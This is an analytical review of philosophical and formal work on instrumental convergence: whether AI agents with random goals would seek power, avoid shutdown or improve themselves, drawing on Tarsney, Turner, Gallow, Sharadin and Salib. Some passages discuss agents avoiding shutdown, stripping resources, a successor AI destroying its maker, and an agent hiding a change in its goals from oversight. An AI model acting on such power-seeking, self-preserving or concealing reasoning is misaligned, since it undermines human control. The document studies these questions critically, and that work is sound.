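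That treatment leaves out much of what makes self-improvement a hard decision. An agent that rewrites its own program may change its goals, which Tarsney's assumptions exclude. It may also use up something it wanted to keep. Suppose the agent values unused computing time, so that succeeding with time left over and succeeding without it are different outcomes. Training makes success more likely but rules out success with time left over. Neither position, trained or untrained, then includes all the options of the other.

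Permuted inclusion does rank the trained position higher, but this depends on a strange consequence of assuming complete ignorance about what agents want, including what they would mind losing. Under that assumption, a random agent is as likely to prefer having used up its computing time as having kept it, so using the time doesn't, on average, leave it worse off.

### What an agent will pay for power

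Tarsney also considers an agent that can reach a stronger position only by risking a bad outcome. Suppose the stronger position is worth 0.6 to the agent, the weaker one 0.4 and failure 0. An attempt that fails with probability p is worth 0.6 × (1 − p), which is more than 0.4 when p is below one third. The training example gives the same figures if success is worth 1 and training uses up nothing, so the agent should train even at a 30% risk of ruining its chances altogether.

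In general, the agent accepts any risk below

(stronger position − weaker position) ÷ (stronger position − failure).

If the stronger position is better by interiority, this limit is above zero for every agent that has goals. Under inclusion it can be zero. For example, an agent whose favourite option is A has no reason to risk anything to add C to a menu of A and B.

The propositions don't set a minimum above zero for this limit, and it can be tiny. If the stronger position is worth 0.401 instead of 0.6, the agent accepts a risk of at most a quarter of one per cent. The limit also varies between agents that face the same choice. In the earlier example, one position gives three outcomes equal chances and the stronger one can raise the chance of any of them to a half. An agent that values only A would accept a risk of up to one third to reach the stronger position. An agent that values A and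 B equally already has a two-thirds chance of getting A or B, and the stronger position would raise that to three quarters, so it would accept a risk of at most one ninth.

Tarsney has therefore proved that every agent would give up something for power by interiority. Whether it would give up as much as a particular improvement requires depends on numbers that his framework doesn't specify. He says the most interesting calculation would be how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and it would lose a lot by failing. That would need well-motivated assumptions about where the agent's utilities come from and what it would have to risk.

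### Kinds of power that no ranking can compare

The four rankings leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking that compares every pair of positions is even weakly convergent (Proposition 5). The proof uses two positions that help different agents. With three outcomes, one position lets the agent remove an outcome of its choice, leaving the other two with a chance of 1/2 each. The other position lets the agent raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the rest.

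An agent that is easy to please gives two of the three outcomes a utility of 1 and the third 0, while an agent that is hard to please gives only one outcome a utility of 1 and the other two 0.

| Position | Worth to an agent that is easy to please | Worth to an agent that is hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one outcome | 1 | 1/2 |
| Boost one outcome | 4/5 | 3/5 |

Most random agents will choose to remove an outcome if nearly all of them are easy to please, and to boost one if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's three conditions allow both possibilities, so any ranking of the two positions gives the wrong prediction for some population of agents.

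He considers one natural measure of power, which is the highest probability the agent could give a set of outcomes, averaged over every set. Removing an outcome scores about 0.69 on this measure and boosting one scores 0.65. The measure would therefore mislead anyone who used it to predict the choices of hard-to-please agents.

Capability improvements can easily differ in this way. One might be a backup that rules out the worst failure, and another a faster search algorithm that makes the best result more likely. If an agent can make only one of them, we can't predict which it will choose just from knowing that both would make it more capable.

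### Why near-absolute power escapes this limit

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so it is worth as much to an agent as its favourite outcome, whether the agent is easy or hard to please. It also gives the agent every lottery available from any other position, so no agent prefers another position to it. The difficulty in Proposition 5 arises only when each of the two positions has options that are not available from the other.

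Real agents could at best come close to absolute power, but Tarsney points out that expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change. Suppose a position lets the agent give any outcome a 99% chance, with the remaining 1% split evenly between the other two. That position is worth 0.995 to the easy-to-please agent and 0.99 to the hard-to-please one. If the hard-to-please agent could otherwise only remove an outcome, it would accept a risk of failure of just under 50% to gain this near-absolute power. The easy-to-please agent would not seek this power, since removing the bad outcome is already worth 1 to it.

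The risk an agent will accept to gain power therefore still depends on how good its prospects are without that power. If those prospects are already worth 0.95, even near-absolute power worth 0.99 justifies a risk of only about 4%. Tarsney expects his results to be most predictive for agents with superhuman abilities and a good chance of near-absolute power. He thinks they may be relatively uninformative in a world like the present one, where nobody comes close to such power and seeking it is dangerous.

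### Options in Turner and colleagues' model

The best-known theorems on this subject predate Tarsney's and appear in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. The agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. A policy gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward.

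They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn rewards from there, across many possible reward functions:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from this state − reward for being in it now).

The definition subtracts the reward for the agent's present state because the agent can't affect it. The factor at the front turns a total into something like a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown, modelled as a state the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With n such states to choose from, the power is n/(n + 1). The gain from each further option shrinks quickly, and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

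Turner and colleagues prove two main results about agents with unknown goals. The first is that a state with more options tends to give an agent more power than another state if its available paths include a relabelled copy of the other's. The second is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. If two actions lead into separate regions, and one region contains a relabelled copy of the paths through the other, entering the larger region is optimal for most reward functions.

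"Most" here means that, of all the ways to shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down or enter a room where it can settle at A or B, and these three states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the other four favour the room.

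A related theorem covers more complicated environments, including the video game Pac-Man, for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen, whereas a surviving player can settle in thousands of other places. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real score. The majority can also be large. In a small example, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise the guaranteed minimum share of shuffles that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three quarters.

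More power isn't always worth a delay, even in this model. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can either move towards a choice of three final states or go straight to one of two of them. With rewards set at random as before, the first option gives more power (3/4 against 2/3). But it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because an agent that prefers one of the two nearer states gets there sooner by going straight to it.

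Another appendix deals with an agent that improves its own policy for reaching one of five final states. Before it has learned anything, it acts at random, and with the same kind of random rewards its power is 1/2. Its power is 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. This calculation ignores the effort of learning. In the example, the agent would have to find the routes to the last two states among a number of actions that is ten billion digits long. Finding them would raise its power by 1/12, so an agent with anything else to do should not search for them.

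### Resources spread over regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly, in a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. These actions may consume or produce resources. The agent's goal is to maximise the total value of the regions' final states.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems depend on a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces some extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later generate more than that. They prove that if the agent doesn't care what happens in the region and can spare the resources, taking the cheap lunch doesn't harm its goal. If the extra resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise get, every optimal plan extracts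 resources from the region. This is also true of a region the agent does care about, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than any difference the region's own state could make. For example, if that difference is at most 5 units, a gain of 6 is enough.

This definition excludes most of the tradeoffs that made the training example a real decision. A cheap lunch must replace whatever resources it uses, and delay doesn't matter because only the final state counts. The chess robot's rewrite isn't a cheap lunch, because the robot never gets back the 12 games' worth of time it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they can represent intelligence enhancement only crudely, for instance by letting the agent act more often once it has certain resources. Their agent is more or less omniscient, so it has little reason to improve its reasoning. They suggest that modeling more limited agents might reveal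 further convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates its theorems with a universe made of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and 1s in some regions count for more. If 1s in a region count for nothing, the agent destroys nearly every bit there, as long as there are enough 0s to change elsewhere. If they count for something, the agent still leaves at most one 0 in the region, because it can destroy one 0 to get the energy to change another.

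They infer that a powerful AI with no preferences about people would strip the places where people live of resources, unless doing so used more resources than it yielded. They think that exception is implausible, and point out that each square metre of land gets about ten million joules of sunlight a day. But the theorems depend on how much energy the agent has left after subtracting what it uses to collect that sunlight, and on whether people resist.

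Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that designers would choose how much each region counts. If they made the region where people live count heavily, the agent would move resources into it. But in the universe of bits, the agent fills a heavily weighted region with 1s, which is good for the inhabitants only if they want 1s. So the designers would also have to specify correctly what a good state of the region is.

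### Thorstad's objections

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk. One, which he calls premise shifting, is that the usual argument for catastrophe depends on agents seeking enough power to permanently disempower humanity, while the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Power in their sense just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include saving the whales.

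Turner and colleagues can reply that they already wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. The objection is weaker against the claim that agents would acquire capabilities, since money and better tools would also help an agent that wants to save the whales. Even an agent that wants power might not need to take it from others. Tarsney gives the example of a group ordering pizza in which everyone is so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without disempowering anyone else.

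The Dreamland problem is Thorstad's objection to counting states. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that going there is optimal for most reward functions. For example, if the agent could settle in any of 16 states in Dreamland or four outside, all with different rewards, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in 80% of shuffles of those rewards. If Turner and colleagues accept this result, the threat they describe has an easy fix, which is to build Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see the 16 states as much the same, Thorstad thinks they give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

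The better reply is to accept that the states are much the same and, before counting, merge those that no plausible goal would distinguish. Dreamland then counts as one state, and the highest reward falls there in only 20% of shuffles. Outcomes in the outside world stay separate because the differences between them matter for many goals. This restores the theorem's original conclusion about shutdown, but somebody has to decide which differences matter to agents. The result can't be more reliable than that decision, and it no longer holds in complete ignorance of what agents want.

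Thorstad also objects that shuffled rewards don't influence behaviour. An agent acts on its own values, whatever most rearrangements of them would favour. The number of rearrangements that favour an action might still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with those values instead, but Thorstad doubts that an intelligent agent with reasonable training could have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had those values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal.

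Turner and colleagues concede part of this. They count every shuffle equally, but note that some are more likely in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They respond that specifying one may be hard. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. A fraction that small would matter a great deal if training produced goals almost at random, but hardly at all if it reliably produced the goals designers want. These theorems don't model training, though Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

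Tarsney's results for inclusion and interiority offer a stronger reply, because their proofs don't shuffle anything. If a resource adds power by interiority, an agent will choose it whatever its goal, so neither the way training picks goals nor the number of states in Dreamland matters. But the resource must improve the agent's prospects for every possible goal, and an investment in capabilities doesn't do that if it uses up anything that some agent would want to keep.

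## Whether agents with random goals would favour self-improvement

Gallow asks what can be predicted about an agent's choices when no option is best for every possible goal. He takes a decision with known options and consequences, draws the agent's desires at random, and works out which option those desires make rational. If random desires favour one of n options more than 1/n of the time, he counts that option as convergent in a weak sense. He keeps the decision fixed because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face.

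### Desires about whole worlds

Gallow represents an agent's desires by giving a number to each "world", meaning each way that everything might turn out. He draws these numbers at random, under three conditions. The average is the same for every world. A number is as likely to be above that average by any given amount as below it by the same amount. And knowing how much the agent likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others. He intends these conditions to reflect Bostrom's view that an agent of any intelligence could want almost anything.

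For almost any choice, there are some desires that favour it. Gallow's Proposition 1 states that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each of them over the other. Even keeping one's goals can be a mistake. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, although pressing it will make the agent want to press the right one. If the agent refused to press the left button, it would keep its goal but never achieve any of it.

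Whether any desires make an act better than all its alternatives depends on how much the description of a world includes. In what Gallow calls a small-world decision, two different acts can lead to the same world. In a grand-world decision they can't, because the description includes what the agent did. Suppose an agent can either choose any world and get it for certain, or take an uncertain act that might produce any of them. In a small-world decision, no desires make the uncertain act better than every certain one, since the agent can pick its favourite world. In a grand-world decision, getting something by luck and getting it on purpose count as different worlds, so an agent that enjoys surprises may prefer the uncertain act. More generally, by Proposition 2, every act in a grand-world decision is the single best choice for infinitely many desires.

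Gallow thinks that real agents face grand-world decisions. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might dislike stopping to gather resources, and a small-world model rules this out from the start. He notes that the theorems of Turner and colleagues and of Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume small worlds. In the training example, the agent values success equally whether or not it has trained, apart from the 10 units it loses by training. In a grand-world version with random desires, it might love succeeding without training but hate succeeding after training.

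### How much an act leaves to chance

According to Proposition 3, random desires are just as likely to favour A over B as B over A, for any two acts A and B. Any desires that favour A can be flipped, so that each world the agent liked more than average becomes one it likes less than average by the same amount. The flipped desires favour B by as much as the original ones favoured A, and under Gallow's conditions the two sets of desires are equally likely. The result also holds in small-world decisions.

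With three or more options, the odds need no longer be equal. Proposition 4 adds the assumption that the agent's liking for each world follows the same bell curve. Under that assumption, an act in a grand-world decision is more likely to be the best one if it leaves less to chance. Gallow measures this by squaring the probability that the act gives to each world, adding the squares and taking the square root:

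concentration of an act = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

An act that is certain to produce one world scores 1, and an act that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds scores √(4 × 1/16) = 0.5. The spread-out act's expected utility is an average over four worlds. The agent probably likes some of them and dislikes others, so the average tends to be moderate. The certain act's expected utility depends on only one world, so it is more often very high or very low. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of several acts.

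The effect is modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the act that leaves least to chance is best about 38% of the time, the next 33%, and the one that leaves most to chance 29%. The figures are similar for a choice between one act with a certain outcome and two acts that could each lead to any of four separate worlds: about 40% for the certain act and 30% for each of the others.

By Proposition 5, each act in a grand-world decision with n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. An act has an even chance of beating any one rival. If it has already beaten some rivals, it is probably a good act by the agent's standards, so its chance of beating the next one is at least even. Multiplying these chances gives the minimum. Proposition 3 also implies a maximum of 50%, because an act must beat every rival to be chosen and has only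 an even chance of beating any one of them.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Self-improvement is usually the first step of a longer plan, so Gallow also has to specify how an agent chooses when it will face more choices later. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, which means it predicts its later choices and takes them as given when it chooses now. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it, even if a later step no longer looks best when the time comes.

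The two usually behave alike, so Gallow needs an unusual case, Pay for Ignorance, to tell them apart. An agent that wants only paperclips first chooses whether to pay 90 of them, and then whether to pay 1. Someone who is never wrong has already predicted the second choice, and has given the agent 100 paperclips if the prediction was that it would pay the 1. The agent learns the prediction before its second choice unless it pays the 90.

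| First choice | Second choice | Prize already given | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 90 | Pay 1 | 100 | 9 |
| Pay 90 | Keep 1 | 0 | −90 |
| Keep 90 | Pay 1 | 100 | 99 |
| Keep 90 | Keep 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gallow supposes that the agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act one would be most glad to learn one had chosen. While the agent is ignorant of the prediction, it would be glad to learn that it will pay the 1 paperclip, since that means it already has the 100. Once it knows the prediction, paying only loses it a paperclip. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would refuse to pay if it knew, which would leave it with nothing, so it pays 90 to stay ignorant and ends up with 9. A resolute agent would pay the 1 as planned even if it knew, so it keeps the 90 and ends up with 99. An agent that can bind its later self to a plan does as well as the resolute one.

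### A bias towards having more choices

In Gallow's Take or Wait, an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are five prizes and the agent must take the last one if it gets that far. A resolute agent has five plans, one for each prize. Each plan is certain to work, so random desires are equally likely to favour any of them, and only one takes the first prize. A sophisticated agent compares the first prize with the best of the other four, and it prefers the first prize 20% of the time. Either way, the agent waits on the first day 80% of the time.

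This is consistent with Proposition 3, because the agent is equally likely to prefer either prize in any pair. The agent is likely to wait because waiting is the first step of four plans. Gallow finds that, all else equal, agents with random goals favour choices that lead to more choices.

His next case shows that favouring more choices is different from favouring survival. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most five rounds there are six plans, and five of them begin by playing. An agent that picks a plan uniformly at random therefore has a five-in-six chance of playing at least once, and about a one-in-three chance of dying. A risky self-modification that opens up further choices if it succeeds has the same structure, so an agent biased towards more choices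 could choose it even over a safe alternative.

Gallow says a sophisticated agent would take the safe option more often than a resolute one, though both would be more likely to play. That difference is doubtful, because if the agent's desires stay fixed and nobody has predicted its choices, backward induction leads to the plan that looks best at the start. The two kinds of agent should therefore act alike here.

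Gallow uses the same reasoning to argue that agents would be biased towards keeping their desires. Suppose an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between two prizes, while changing them would lead it to take the first prize for certain. Keeping its desires gives the agent a choice of two possible worlds, while changing them leads to only one. If the agent's liking for each world follows the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three. Agents would therefore have some bias against self-improvement that might alter their goals.

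### Gallow's verdict on self-improvement

Gallow concludes that agents with random desires are biased towards leaving less to chance, towards having more choices later, and, in many decisions, towards keeping their desires. He finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. He thinks such agents are, if anything, slightly less likely to enhance themselves, because an agent can't easily predict what it will do once its mind has changed. He also suggests that keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than killing it.

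The training example shows how small this effect is. Suppose the agent has three complete plans: give up, attempt the task now, or train and then attempt it. Giving up has only one possible result and scores 1 on Gallow's measure. Attempting the task now succeeds 40% of the time and scores 0.72. Training first can end in four ways, depending on whether the training works and whether the attempt then succeeds, and it scores 0.55. If the agent's desires about these seven worlds follow the same bell curve, it gives up about 38% of the time, attempts the task now 33% of the time, and trains 30% of the time.

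Most of the gap between the agent's chances of training first and of attempting the task at once comes from how the calculation divides up worlds. If the agent cares only whether it trained and whether it succeeded at the task, not whether the training worked, then training leads to two worlds, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Training then leaves exactly as much to chance as attempting the task at once, so the agent is equally likely to choose either. Unpredictability makes the agent less likely to train only to the extent that it cares how its training turns out, apart from whether it succeeds at the task.

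It is also odd that giving up is the most common choice. This happens because the agent is as likely to want failure as success. People who say that an agent would improve itself "whatever its goal" usually mean an agent that is already trying to achieve something, and they are asking whether it would do well to stop and train.

### Control over what happens later

Gallow's propositions compare complete plans, but self-improvement is a first step that many plans share. A commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, raised this objection. The commenter imagined an agent with a million time steps in a world described by a thousand numbers. Ordinary actions change the numbers slightly, while others improve the agent's intelligence, technology or resources, which gives it more control later. The commenter expected most agents with random desires to invest in these improvements early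 and use the extra control afterwards.

Gallow replied that the agent would be biased towards investing, because more plans begin with an investment that opens up further choices, but also biased against it, because those plans are less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example. The commenter then removed both biases by making the world fully predictable and giving the agent the same number of actions whether or not it had invested. The only advantage of investing in better technology was that each later action would change a number by 0.1 instead of 0.01. The commenter argued that two particular sequences of actions might still be equally likely to be preferred to each other, but almost all the best sequences would begin with getting better technology.

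Whether agents with random goals would favour self-improvement depends on how the goals are randomly chosen. Suppose an agent has ten moves to set a dial that starts at 0. Each move raises the dial by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it alone. The agent can also use its first move to fit a gear, so that each of the other nine moves shifts the dial by 10 instead of 1. If the agent wants the dial as close as possible to some whole number between −90 and 90, the gear gets it closer for 150 of the 181 possible targets, leaves it further away for 18 and makes no difference for 13.

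Gallow draws the agent's desires for each sequence of moves independently, so how much it wants one sequence is no guide to how much it wants another, even one that leaves the dial a single notch away. The agent has four first moves, and the same number of sequences follows each. If it is equally likely to favour any sequence, it fits the gear only a quarter of the time. The gear would let it move the dial further, but that doesn't help an agent whose desires are unrelated to where the dial ends up.

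The independence condition therefore explains most of this disagreement. Proposition 3 doesn't need it, and still holds for agents that like similar worlds to a similar degree, provided that the flipped version of any set of desires is as likely as the original. But independence prevents greater control from being more useful than an equal number of weaker options. Other commenters also objected to independence, arguing that worlds with shared features should get similar values. Their objection is good, because an agent with a goal likes worlds in which it achieves that goal, and those worlds differ in many other ways.

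Gallow told one critic that he had chosen the most natural way to spread probabilities over desires, and asked what would be better. That is hard to answer because someone has to decide which worlds count as similar. An agent might care about the dial's position, the number of moves or the noise the gear makes, and only the first of these gives it a reason to want the gear. Whether most random agents would seek more control therefore depends partly on which features of the world they are assumed to care about.

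### Where Gallow and Tarsney disagree

Tarsney also assigns utilities at random, but he doesn't require them to be independent or flipped desires to be as likely as the originals. This allows populations in which nearly every agent is easy to please. Gallow's conditions exclude such populations because the flipped version of an easily pleased agent would be hard to please.

A more important difference is that two of Tarsney's positions can lead to the same outcomes, so one position can offer everything another does and more. His results for inclusion and interiority depend on this. Outcomes never overlap this way in Gallow's grand worlds, because no world that follows from training could also follow from acting at once. Tarsney's results that rely on swapping the names of outcomes can still apply, and they fit Gallow's finding about Take or Wait, where waiting offers four prizes and taking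 the first offers one.

Gallow complains that power is trivially worth having if an agent can get it without sacrifice or risk. Tarsney defends his results against this complaint by replying that they also show that agents will accept some risk to gain power. This answers the charge of triviality, but it doesn't address Gallow's other concern, that an agent might object to the steps it has to take to gain power.

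Tarsney discusses that possibility only briefly and leaves the full analysis to another paper. He accepts that if agents can have preferences about their own actions, no goal is absolutely convergent, because an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to pursuing it. But if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so he suspects that such agents would still be more likely than not to choose the stronger position.

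In the training example, training is worth 50 and acting now is worth 40. Suppose the agent also likes or dislikes training for its own sake, by an amount equally likely to fall anywhere between −20 and 20. It trains unless it dislikes training by more than 10, so it trains 75% of the time. It always trains if the range is −5 to 5, and it trains 52.5% of the time if the range is −200 to 200.

Tarsney's suspicion is right in this case, but his conclusion is informative only if the agent cares more about results than about how it gets them. When the agent's feelings about training far outweigh everything else, its chance of training approaches Gallow's even odds. Gallow's independence condition goes further, removing any link between how much the agent values success with training and how much it values success without it. Such an agent has no goal that training could help it achieve, so random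 desires don't favour training.

### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin examines the idea that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal, and Sharadin asks what "promotes" could mean in that claim. His analysis doesn't involve drawing desires at random.

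An act could be said to promote a goal if it makes success more likely, but this definition must specify what the act is compared with. Comparing it with doing nothing fails when doing nothing is the best move. If a job candidate will get the job only by leaving the hiring committee alone, then leaving them alone promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing, because it is doing nothing. Comparing the act with not doing it fails for a candidate who could secure the job by writing to either of two people, and would write to the second if he didn't write to the first. Writing to the first guarantees him the job but doesn't make it more likely, since he would have got it anyway.

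Comparing the chance of success before and after the act doesn't work either. Sharadin imagines an academic who has a 91% chance of tenure because he will probably publish regularly. If he publishes only now and then, his chance falls to 75%. By this comparison, publishing now and then works against his goal, even though never publishing would leave him with a 0.1% chance.

Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Publishing occasionally promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. He applies this to Bostrom's claim. Acquiring extreme resources instead of none would help with almost any goal, but that should worry us only if agents often had to choose between the two. People could prevent that choice from arising by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. Acquiring extreme resources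 instead of moderate ones would be more dangerous, but it doesn't help with many goals. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum can buy it as easily with one dollar as with a million.

Some philosophers hold instead that an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely, as counting another grain of sand does for an agent that wants to count them all. On this account, extra resources promote a goal only if having them is part of the goal. But then sharpening an axe wouldn't promote the goal of cutting down a tree. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of the account usually add that raising the chance of success also promotes a goal. That brings back the question of which alternative the act should be compared with.

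For goals such as calculating digits of π, where there is always more to do, extreme resources would be more useful than moderate ones. Sharadin answers that pursuing extreme resources may still be worse, because it is harder and can fail in more damaging ways. He also cites Gallow to support the view that such goals are not the majority of possible goals. That support is weak, because Gallow's propositions don't distinguish limited goals from unlimited ones.

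Sharadin's account fits the training example well because an expected utility calculation also compares particular alternatives. Training promotes success compared with acting now, since it raises the average chance from 40% to 60%, but not compared with borrowing a tool that gives a 70% chance. An act that promotes a goal in this sense may still have downsides that outweigh the benefit. The break-even rule depends on how strong an agent's reasons are, which Sharadin deliberately leaves aside.

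His argument is also aimed at extreme acquisition, and it hardly counts against moderate self-improvement. Agents with a very wide range of goals might have good reason to learn a useful skill or buy a better tool, but no reason to take over the world's energy supply. Sharadin disagrees with Bostrom mainly about how much an agent needs to acquire for most goals, while Gallow disagrees with his critics about whether the agent's desires give it any use for the extra capability.

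### Whether real goals resemble random draws

None of these philosophers claims that the goals of actual AI agents are random. Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument, but calls it a fair concern that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than any of the countless alternatives. Tarsney says his results leave open whether future agents will predictably have values that make them uninterested in power. One commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that actual training methods produce.

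Random draws are still a fair test of an argument that is supposed to work without information about goals. If someone predicts self-improvement from intelligence alone, Gallow can fairly ask how often it would be rational for agents we know only to be intelligent. The answer depends on whether similar worlds get similar values and on how much agents care about means, so the prediction does require information about goals.

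Both assumptions are easier to judge for an agent trained to produce results. A system that values a correct program will probably value it whether it wrote the program by hand or built a tool first, which violates independence and makes the tool worth considering. Training may also make the system averse to certain methods, and there is no reason to expect that it was equally likely to make the system attracted to them. The slight bias against self-improvement that Gallow finds is therefore very weak evidence of what the system will do, and so is any count of how many possible goals would favour the tool.

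## The risk that an improved agent will have different goals

So far, the training example has assumed that training leaves the agent's goals alone. Suppose instead that successful training also changes those goals with probability d, and that a changed agent achieves nothing the original agent values. Successful training is then worth 80 × (1 − d) to the original agent, and the plan to train is worth

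0.5 × 80 × (1 − d) + 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 50 − 40d.

Acting now is worth 40, so training is the better choice only when d is below 0.25. Above 0.25, the agent should turn down training, even though training has an even chance of doubling its skill.

### How much goal change an agent can risk

The limit depends on what the changed agent would do. If its new goals overlap enough with the old ones that it achieves half as much of what the original agent wanted, the limit rises to 0.5. If it works against the old goals and the original agent would value the result at −40, the limit falls to about 0.17.

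Keeping a copy of the old program also helps. If the copy can recognise changed goals and take over again, a change in goals leaves the agent where it started, with an attempt worth 40. Training is then worth 50 − 20d, and the limit on d is again 0.5. If the copy recognises only half of the changes, the limit is one third. But unlike the chess robot's failed rewrite, an agent with new goals has a reason to hide the change, because it would achieve little if the old version took over.

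When effort was the only downside of training, having more tasks made training worth more effort. The risk of goal change is different because it affects every task. With N tasks worth 100 each, the agent should train only if d, the chance that training changes its goals, is below 0.5 − 0.25/N. Going from one task to a hundred therefore raises the limit from 0.25 to just under 0.5, but adding more tasks can never raise it to 0.5. At d = 0.5, successful training doubles the agent's chance of success but leaves only a 50% chance that it still wants to succeed, so the two effects cancel out.

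The risk accumulates when an agent improves itself repeatedly. If each successful round has a 5% chance of changing the agent's goals, the chance that they stay the same through ten rounds is about 60%. To raise that to 90%, the agent would have to reduce the risk to about 1% per round. An agent that expects to improve itself many times therefore needs much more reliable methods than one that trains only once.

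### An AI and its successor

Salib argues that most AIs that could improve themselves would have good reason not to, because the improved AI might not share their goals. He starts from the standard argument that advanced AI endangers people. That argument combines Bostrom's claims about final and instrumental goals with the claim that a capable system would be hard to align, meaning hard to give the goals its makers intend. He points out that the argument applies equally when the maker is another AI.

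In his simplest case, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful system and directs it to collect steel. The new system starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on, and when the maker tries to interfere, the new system destroys it.

The first AI might try to prevent this by copying its goal into its successor. But if it values only the paper clips it makes itself, the successor will value only those that the successor makes, and the two will compete for metal. Salib expects goals of this kind to be common because developers usually reward a system for what it does itself. A system that got a reward whenever anyone made a paper clip would learn very little.

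An AI could also retrain itself using the same objective function (scoring formula) that developers used to train it. Salib thinks this could still change its goals because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that was only correlated with a high score during training. He cites an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a virtual environment that always had more chests than keys. When it was later given twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

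An AI trained to make paper clips might learn to value bending metal, because bending earned it rewards. Further training could then lead it to discover that casting is more efficient, and to value casting instead. It would make more paper clips, but the retraining would be a serious failure by the standards of the earlier AI, which valued bending.

Salib considers goal misgeneralisation the likely outcome for highly capable systems trained on rewards. Many goals fit the same rewards, so a system will probably learn an unintended one first. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. For example, people can plan their morning more easily around finding food than around having the most descendants. An AI could copy its objective function into a successor, but its learned goals are spread over billions of parameters. It would have to interpret those parameters before it could make sure that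 a more capable system shared its goals. Researchers trying to align AI with human goals face the same obstacle.

This argument undermines part of Salib's case about copied goals. If rewards don't determine what a system learns to value, then rewarding an AI for its own paper clips doesn't ensure that it cares who makes them. Salib also suggests that once a system starts pursuing a goal, it may learn more efficiently by building on that goal than by starting again. If so, an AI that continues its own training is less likely to end up with new goals than one that trains a successor from scratch. He gives good reasons to think d is above zero, but none to think it is above 0.25 for every kind of training.

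### Improvements that leave goals alone

An agent could become more capable without retraining by running many exact copies of itself, which would start with the same goals. But Salib argues that copies with self-referential goals would be rivals, and that large groups often behave in ways their members don't want, as corporations and governments do. The agent could reduce both problems by giving each copy a short task and deleting the copy afterwards. This would work less well for projects in which the copies must remember what they did and make their own plans.

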